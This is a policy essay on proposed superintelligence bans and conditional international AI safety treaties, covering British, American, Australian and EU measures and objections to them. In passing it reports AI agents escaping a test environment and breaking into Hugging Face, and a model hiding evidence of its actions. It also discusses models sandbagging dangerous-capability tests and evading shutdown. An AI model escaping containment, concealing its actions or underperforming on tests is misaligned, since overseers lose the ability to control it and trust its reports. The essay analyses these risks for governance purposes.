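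China set out its general policy in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN and wants countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk, but it opposes exclusive groups and trade barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. It is therefore more open than the United States to an international body, but would probably object to a treaty that enforced its rules by cutting outsiders off from chips.

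The initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control, and Xi used almost the same words at an AI conference in Shanghai. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also made human control his core principle. Governments can easily agree on this while nobody has defined how much control is enough.

### What the UK bill would do

ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September and told the Commons that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

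ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its effects. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Courts would not have to compare the system's intelligence with a human's. But the definition doesn't require general intelligence, so it might cover a specialised hacking system that could shut down police and military networks.

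As with other definitions of superintelligence, nobody could test it safely, so most of the draft deals with three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary would have to include compute. Designated suppliers would record who used their chips, how much computing power they used and, where known, for what purpose.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest superintelligence is near. The draft lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction.
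- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as one of them, and pursuing it would be a crime.

The draft sets no FLOP limit, so it would not become obsolete if AI systems came to need less compute. Its weakness is that it treats some ordinary work as a step towards superintelligence. For example, a British security firm might train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find security flaws. This would improve one of the skills listed in the draft, which appears to count such work as facilitating superintelligence. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment, and good intentions would not be a defence. The same rules would apply to the government's cyber agencies.

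The ban on automated research may be too narrow. It covers only AI systems that shape research without a person's approval before each important stage, so an engineer could apparently make the work legal by clicking "approve" without checking it. The section on skills avoids this problem by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and drafters could use the same wording for research.

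One power in the draft resembles a complete conditional clause. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if they reasonably believed that a listed skill was reaching or approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The developer would have to stop or change its work even if it had broken no rule. Inspectors could enter its premises and test its systems.

The direction would lapse after at most six months unless the Home Secretary found that the risk remained and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it. Most of the treaty drafts have no comparable provision. Like Karnofsky's buffer, the power could take effect before a model became dangerous. But the draft does not specify the level at which any skill becomes dangerous, so a minister would have wide discretion.

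The draft bill would also require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement whose main purpose was a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The agreement should include inspections, limits on precursors and measures to persuade other states to join. Britain would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and publish its negotiating objectives. The bill requires talks with Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) but leaves talks with China to the minister's judgement. It does not list an exit condition among the agreement's terms, so its supporters want a treaty with a standing ban, not a conditional one.

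### Support in Parliament and the government's refusal

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They were about one in twenty of the members of the two houses.

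ControlAI also has a longer list of supporters for a weaker request, binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome in July that more than 125 parliamentarians backed it. Such regulation could consist of licences and tests, so the figure does not show how many want a ban.

The Labour peer Lord Hunt argued in February, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, that Britain should lead efforts to reach an agreement. He thought even the leading military powers had reason to join, because they could lose control of weapons systems that contained AI. His precedents included the conventions on chemical weapons and landmines, which Britain helped to negotiate. Britain also gave up weapons of its own under those treaties, whereas an AI treaty would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China.

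The UK government declined to support the superintelligence bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

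Lawyers disputed the second point. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on copied material without a licence risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to commit a crime. British copyright law also does not easily apply to training in other countries. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of an image generator after accepting that it had no evidence the training took place in the UK.

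The Commons had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs debate a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November, but it appears that no debate took place. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support. Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP due to lead the 19 November debate, wanted the government to use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation on regulation.

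The British government rejected a proposal from the House of Lords that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems as a last resort. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a national shutdown power, but it also strengthens the case for an international agreement.

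### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted such an agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public good.

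Burnham worried most about recursive self-improvement, which he thought had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He called it a tipping point but did not propose requiring anyone to slow down once it was reached. The third guardrail could help with verification, and the second might provide some of the evidence a declaring body would need. The compact would still need a trigger, an obligation and an exit condition.

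The UK AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but remained "highly uncertain" about the pace. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that G20 leaders are due to consider the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The institute will publish proposed technical standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes the United States and China, but its leaders decide by consensus, so Trump could block any text he regarded as global regulation.

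### The bill in Congress

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The permanent ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The second criterion resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty. According to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, the ban also covers systems with warning traits, including evading shutdown, recursive self-improvement, making unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so some existing models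 might already fall under the ban.

The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is less than the estimates for GPT-4. The bill counts both integer and floating-point operations, so it avoids the counting fault in Miotti's draft treaty. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, developers could not train or modify covered models, or deploy unreleased ones. Read literally, the ban on modification would also prevent a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety problem.

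The pause would start when the law took effect, without any finding of danger. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced models. This end condition is easier to check than a scientific consensus on safety, but it reflects the government's readiness more than the danger from AI. A president could shorten the pause by filling the department's posts quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

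Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The government could also dissolve companies and seize their assets, according to HK01. Even so, some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

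The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says these would aim to prevent the development of superintelligence outside the United States. But under the US Constitution, the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. An unwilling president could hold a few fruitless meetings and claim to have complied. The British bill's duty to seek an agreement has a similar weakness, though its twice-yearly meetings and published objectives would make delay easier to see.

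In early November, both versions of the American bill were still in committee. They will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Their prospects improved somewhat on 3 November, when Democrats won control of both houses, as HK01 reports. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, urged her party to make a pause and a ban priorities on its first day in power. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

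When Amodei published his proposals for slowing AI on 30 November, Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams.

### Canada, Australia and the EU

Breese mentions proposed superintelligence laws in Britain, the EU and the United States, but none in Canada, although AI agents reportedly attacked a Canadian government body. Sobel's bill would make Canada one of the first countries Britain had to consult about a worldwide ban.

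In Australia, the independent MP Andrew Gee introduced a bill on 7 September that would require certain advanced AI systems to have a shutdown mechanism. The government could intervene in serious circumstances, but this power would otherwise remain dormant. The bill would also halt construction of new AI data centres until Parliament had established safeguards and voted to lift the ban. The House of Representatives had not scheduled further debate, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*. Neither measure needs a treaty, but a ban on Australian data centres might move construction to other countries.

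Middle powers have shown more interest in an international trigger, but under the declaration led by Finland and Norway, a trigger would only start talks.

The EU's AI Act already works partly like a conditional clause, with a trigger, a body that can act on it and a way to examine the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model, ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer that refuses to comply. But withdrawing a model would not stop its developer from training a successor, and training is the stage that most of the treaty drafts try to control.

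## The objection that conditional treaties are premature

A government that declines to sign a conditional treaty can give a respectable reason, which is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good one. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has shown that AI poses the danger the treaty would guard against.
2. Nobody can yet define the signs of that danger.
3. Governments cannot yet check whether other governments comply.
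4. A text agreed now would bind states to the wrong rule.

States should therefore wait.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made an influential case for doubting the danger. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, summarises their warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) ask who would decide what "safe" means, and they think an agreement with the wrong rules could undermine the peace and security it aimed to promote. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises the most detailed doubts about checking compliance, arguing that better monitoring can also mean better spying.

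Waiting makes sense only if someone uses it to find out what the treaty should say, and most of these writers propose ways to use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and Daley wants rival states to test monitoring equipment together. McBride and Thierer accept all four premises but also hold that safety agreements will never bind authoritarian states. If they are right about that, a later treaty would be no better than an early one.

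### What preparation costs if the danger never comes

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies to an immediate halt, such as the one MIRI proposes. It is weaker against an obligation that takes effect only if set conditions are met, because that would stop nothing if AI stayed normal. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict "speed limits". Both sides could support the same conditional treaty without settling this dispute, and the treaty's tests would provide some of the evidence they lack.

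This reply assumes that preparation is cheap, and financially it is. IFP asks Congress to give CAISI, the American testing centre, at least $84 million a year. IFP chose its recommendations partly because they should be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. For example, records of chip sales also help enforce export controls.

The bigger drawback of preparation is that it could reveal secrets. Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size and let monitors follow them. Neither country has to stop anything, but the monitors might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do military work. They could also keep the data and use better AI systems to extract more from it later. A sceptical government would take these risks from the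 first day to guard against something it does not expect.

Governments also need officials who can run such a system. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the United States nor China has mature institutions for governing frontier AI as a national-security technology.

The claim that a conditional treaty requires little of sceptics is therefore convincing if its early duties are incident reports, shared test methods and chip records that each country keeps for itself. It is much less convincing if foreign monitors enter data centres at the start. The two-stage trigger suggested earlier would delay their entry until tests gave cause for concern, but the monitors would then have less time to learn what normal activity looks like.

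### Who defines the trigger

McBride and Thierer cite research showing that people in the same country disagree about what a well-aligned model would look like. This is a strong objection to a treaty that requires AI to be "safe" or "fair". A treaty with a narrow trigger needs less agreement, because governments with very different values could agree that a model had copied itself onto a computer without permission. They would mainly need a reliable test, but Scholefield and colleagues report that people in the field consider testing an immature science, or even an "art".

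Negotiators could write a fixed threshold into the treaty or let experts set one. With a fixed threshold, companies know whether the rules apply to them and officials have little room to favour anyone, but the number goes out of date. Lawmakers have tended to delegate. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act leaves it to the AI Office to revise the compute threshold, while President Biden's executive order left this to the commerce secretary. A Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have left it to a state agency.

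Each of those bodies answers to a government that can overrule it. An international panel would have no government above it, and the United States and China would both try to control its membership. A compromise would be to write the initial number into the treaty and let experts lower it by up to a set amount each year as training became more efficient. Larger changes would need the governments' consent.

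That works for compute, but a trigger based on deception has no obvious starting number. Governments could instead name a test and replace it when testers develop a better one.

Waiting for good definitions may also be a mistake because commitments can help to produce them. Karnofsky argued in his Carnegie Endowment primer that a commitment gives test designers a clear goal, to find out how close a model is to the agreed tripwire. Anthropic's experience offers only limited support for this, since its biology tests were still ambiguous more than two years after its first policy.

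### Paying for verification in advance

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not readings from a scientific instrument. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

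Daley expects the same problem to reinforce itself in AI. A state that fears spying limits what monitors can see, so they are less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in other countries cite this doubt and demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

The researcher Muhammad Amir is more pessimistic about a conditional slowdown. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Most drafts, however, propose inspecting chips and data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years, but it expects technical and political barriers to limit agreements on some other AI activities.

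A treaty could fund the missing verification equipment before anyone needed it. IFP proposes an American programme in which CAISI and industry would form a consortium to build hardware testbeds, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* likewise calls for government support now. The United States could develop the equipment alone, but China would have little reason to trust it if Chinese engineers had not tested it.

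Joint testing has a precedent in the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of its methods. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI, so he suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

The test-ban treaty has a working monitoring network but has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. Good monitoring evidently does not guarantee agreement. Governments that fund verification should therefore also agree in advance on the standard it must meet, or opponents can keep raising that standard.

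A treaty's standard might require the verification system to detect 90% of undeclared training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP within a week. But about 41,000 H100 chips could finish such a run in a week, and a larger cluster would finish sooner. Inspectors would then discover the violation after the model existed, which Daley calls information rather than a warning. The standard would have to specify a faster response for larger clusters.

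### Changing a rule that turns out wrong

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a good example of what critics of early treaties fear. Negotiators wrote detailed rules for mining the deep seabed, an industry that many people expected to develop soon. The United States and several other industrial countries rejected the rules, and governments substantially revised them in 1994, before any commercial mining had begun. Governments had twelve years to correct the mistake because the industry developed slowly, and they are unlikely to have as long with AI.

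A review clause can make corrections faster. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds even countries that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority lower a compute limit but require a formal amendment to introduce a new kind of trigger. However, the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, as in MIRI's draft.

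A framework convention avoids setting the wrong rule by leaving the details to later protocols. These sometimes follow quickly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came two years after its framework convention, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding targets for cutting emissions, did not take effect until 2005, 13 years after states adopted the UN climate convention.

AI could become dangerous before the protocols are in place. A framework convention that leaves the trigger for later would then not halt anything, whereas a treaty with a review clause would already have a trigger in force, though an imperfect one that might stop the wrong company. A review clause therefore seems better for rules that drafters can already write roughly, such as compute limits, and a framework for rules they cannot yet write, such as a test for power seeking.

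### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Supporters of an early treaty can argue that governments accept limits more readily before they know whom the limits will hurt. In 1899, when nobody had a useful bomber, governments meeting in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign.

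Daley applies a weaker version of this argument to AI. He thinks an agreement to exchange warnings is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. If a large lead would be decisive, the country ahead would have no incentive to take part.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt would take 10 points of advantage from the leading country and give the follower 6, while the added safety would be worth 3 points to each. The leader would lose 7 points and the follower would gain 9. A government that puts its chance of being ahead at p can therefore expect 9 − 16p points from signing. At a 50% chance it expects to gain 1 point and signs, but at 80% it expects to lose 3.8 points and refuses. If both governments put their own chances at 60%, both refuse, even though neither knows who will lead. Uncertainty about who will lead therefore helps a treaty only if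 governments are not too optimistic about their own chances.

If governments took the danger more seriously and valued safety at 11 points instead of 3, even a country certain to lead would gain from the halt. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

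American policymakers may already be too confident in their country's lead for uncertainty about who will be ahead to help in reaching a treaty. In January 2025, McBride and Thierer called the United States the clear leader. IFP wants to extend that lead so that the country has more time and can negotiate with more leverage. Amir doubts that China would pause while American companies were ahead. But a dormant obligation would take effect later, when the United States might no longer lead.

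The case for agreeing early would look wrong if governments became more willing to sign as it became clearer which country would lead in AI, or once their capabilities were equal. Nuclear history gives some support to the second possibility, since the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had largely caught up. The case would also be weaker if governments responded mainly to frightening events. Nobody signed any of the drafts in 2023, when the future leader was presumably harder to predict, but the United States and China agreed to a dialogue two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that uncertainty about who will lead may not be enough to bring governments together, although the timing does not prove that the break-in caused the agreement, and a dialogue is much less than a treaty.

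### What the events of 2026 changed

The claim that the danger is unproven has weakened since July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. IFP notes that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less serious incidents. Developers have therefore already lost control of AI systems temporarily, though on a far smaller scale than the proposed treaties are meant to prevent.

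The evidence on capabilities is less clear. In one open-ended AI safety project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest its recent models are improving faster than before, but as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, though IFP cautions that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

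Some experts think there is less time than that. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act and that Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, said superintelligence was arriving. These are opinions, but they matter to the argument for waiting because a treaty that takes several years to negotiate would come too late if Hinton were right.

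The problem of checking compliance remains largely unsolved, especially for research that companies do with models they have already trained. The fear of writing the wrong rule now has more support, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened while models were running tests and would not have set off a trigger based only on the size of a training run. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more computing power to reason, without a new training run.

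But governments that wait may have to improvise. According to Amir, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems had the same vulnerability. IFP fears that public pressure after a serious incident could produce cruder measures, such as a ban on AI data centres. A conditional treaty could at least settle in advance which models must be suspended and whether that includes similar models at other companies.

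Signs of danger are still hard to define. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel without defining a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange might help their officials write a definition.

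## The objection that conditional treaties would do harm

Some critics think a conditional treaty would do harm even if it worked as written. Campaigners for an immediate ban say that waiting for a trigger would let the danger grow until nobody could stop it. Opponents of restrictions say that a treaty would weaken the countries that obeyed it, give a few governments too much power and delay the benefits of AI.

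### Racing to the trigger

A trigger could encourage a race to the brink, as one reader of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty feared. AI development would stay legal until the trigger was reached, and a general halt would then freeze each developer's position. Developers who expected a halt would want to be ahead when it began, so they might buy more chips and cut short their safety work.

Something similar happened in 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out more than 100 nuclear tests, about twice as many as in 1957, as they prepared to suspend testing. But those governments knew roughly when testing would stop. Under a capability trigger, a leading developer that hurried would only bring the halt forward. It might do better to stay just below the trigger and improve its models in ways the trigger doesn't measure, while developers further behind tried to catch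 up. AI companies already race without a treaty, so a trigger would account only for any extra speed.

Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that slowing down would not reduce the threat, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. He would let AI development for defence, science and competitiveness continue. A ban on superintelligence alone would therefore have the same fault as a trigger, because developers could race right up to the forbidden level. ControlAI's British bill avoids this by also restricting precursors, and MIRI's draft avoids it by setting a compute limit that many existing models exceed.

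The racing objection is therefore mainly an argument for a low limit, and a conditional treaty could also set one. Drafters could replace the single halt with several smaller restrictions, so that developers would gain less by reaching any one of them first.

### Finding out too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the driver doesn't know where the edge is and should probably brake.

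Even if everyone knew the level of capability at which models become dangerous, testers would need time to notice that a model had reached it. Suppose that capability, measured for example by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. If the safety institutes declare that the trigger has been met three months after a model reaches the dangerous level, the best models will by then be 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as a model at that level. If developers take another 14 days to stop, the figure rises to about 1.8.

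Drafters could compensate by setting the trigger below the danger line or by speeding up reports. The table shows how capable the best models would be when the institutes declared the trigger met, as a multiple of the danger line. Any figure above 1 means the declaration comes too late.

| Delay before the declaration | Trigger at the danger line, capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger at half that level, doubling every 4 months | Trigger at half that level, doubling every 2 months |
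|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

With a three-month reporting delay and the slower pace, any trigger below about 60% of the danger line would be early enough. If automated research doubled the pace, the trigger would have to be below about 35%. With a one-month delay, a trigger at half the danger line would be early enough at either pace.

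Neither remedy addresses the objection from Yudkowsky and Scher, who doubt that anyone can identify the level at which models become dangerous. If that level were a quarter of what drafters assumed, a trigger set at half the assumed level would already be at twice the real one, and after a three-month delay models would be at 3.4 times the real one.

The delay depends partly on whether anyone is testing models for dangerous capabilities. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, August 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. The company had just said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. A treaty could require developers to keep such teams, or station outside testers in the companies.

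### A reason to wait

Governments that signed a conditional treaty could tell voters they had dealt with the danger. Officials might then treat the absence of a declaration as evidence of safety and put off stricter rules. In his September 2026 TIME article, Miotti asked governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* questions the common assumption that a clear warning would make politicians act. Events since July give some reason for doubt. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, governments opened talks and legislators introduced bills, but no government halted frontier training.

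This evidence also supports agreeing on a response beforehand, because governments had to improvise theirs. In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby calls for a UN-backed plan with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. He argues that separate reactions by countries and companies would be dangerous. But by Miotti's argument, a plan that takes effect only after an AI has broken loose would come too late, so its triggers would have to include earlier signs.

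A conditional treaty would delay governments only if they would otherwise do more. None of the leading AI powers has accepted a ban, and Scher and colleagues think there might be political will for measures that build towards the halt they propose, though not yet for the halt itself. According to the treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, MIRI's researchers are also working on proposals that would only keep open the option to stop later, in case governments want them.

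### The case for a ban instead

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a different argument for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that AI scientists have made no comparable calculation for superintelligence, and that leading ones warn they don't know how to control it.

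His comparison supports putting the burden of proof on developers, as a ban does, unlike a purely dormant obligation. When testers are unsure, people may lose some benefits under a ban but may lose everything under a dormant obligation. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence could cause extinction has a strong reason to prefer losing the benefits.

But Browne's argument is about superintelligence, and governments have to set the limit somewhere below it. The lower the limit, the more harmless systems it forbids and the harder it becomes to persuade sceptics. A treaty could immediately ban the clearest dangers, such as agents that design and run their own training experiments, and impose a wider halt only if a trigger is met. Miotti would probably still think this too weak, but governments could adopt the immediate ban without waiting for agreement on the wider halt.

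### Hiding the evidence

Any trigger based on test results gives developers a reason to avoid results that would activate it. They could test less, report only the weaker results, or train a model to fail the tests. A model might also underperform without the developer intending it, if it could detect that it was being tested and had learned that high scores led to restrictions.

Competition has led companies to hide dangers before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which concealed the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. This is evidence about what managers may do, not about models. The UK institute's report that Anthropic's Mythos tried to hide evidence of its actions is more relevant to models, though hiding an action is different from deliberately failing a test.

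Penalties alone might not prevent concealment. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $10 billion and inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering that it hid results. A developer that cared only about money would hide them unless the fine exceeded $50 billion. If testers worked inside the company and raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the fine would only need to exceed $12.5 billion.

The harm to an honest developer also depends on which models a bad finding halts. If it pauses only the model that failed, as in the paper by Scholefield and colleagues, the developer falls behind its rivals. If rivals have to stop too, the developer still loses money but doesn't fall behind.

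Testers could catch a model that underperforms by briefly training it on the skill they suspect it has, because it would probably recover a hidden ability faster than it could learn a new one. This would not reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. Better design can therefore weaken companies' motive to conceal results, but it cannot guarantee that tests will reveal everything a model can do.

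### Losing the lead

Many American politicians think a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead over China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

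How much the leader loses depends on the treaty's design. If a trigger stopped only the leading American model, Chinese developers could catch up in about six months, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. If every developer stopped at once, the gap would remain, but China would have less reason to sign. Global Times quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks American companies already want others to slow down "while they keep running".

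Dario Amodei's reply is that a modest slowdown gives up little. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports his view that moving from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would sacrifice relatively little. He ranks possible agreements by difficulty:

1. The easiest would forbid obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. It would be harder to agree on tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
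3. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's reply works only if rivals slow down too. Global Times cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. With a gap that small, even a modest slowdown by the United States alone could give China the lead.

### Rewarding those who cheat

A halt could turn a weak secret project into the most advanced in the world. Suppose a government hides some chips and continues at a quarter of the usual pace, so that its models double in capability every 16 months instead of every four. Without a treaty, its rivals' models would improve sixteenfold in those 16 months, leaving its own an eighth as capable. If its rivals had stopped, its models would be twice as capable as theirs.

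Scher worries that the United States and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors arrived to monitor their chips, and then recruit some of their best scientists for secret projects. A dormant treaty would make this worse if inspections began only after the trigger, because governments might have years to prepare. Drafters could prevent that by requiring states to register their chips as soon as they sign. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, which is a good reason to start registration early.

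Supporters of a treaty reply that cheating would be self-defeating. Scher points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep to a treaty. This argument is persuasive for superintelligence, provided leaders believe the warnings, but less so for a secret model that is only somewhat better at hacking than legal ones, because such a model would be useful and might not endanger its owner.

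### Concentrating power

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence by asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary of his argument, if proving safety requires a finished system, governments will need one authorised place to build it. Governments, which already control armies and police, would then also control the most powerful technology ever made. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

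His prediction fits several of the proposals. MAGIC is a single authorised laboratory, and Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one condition for ending their halt. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no such laboratory. It would still require evidence that a paused model had become safe, but testers could gather some of it from less capable systems.

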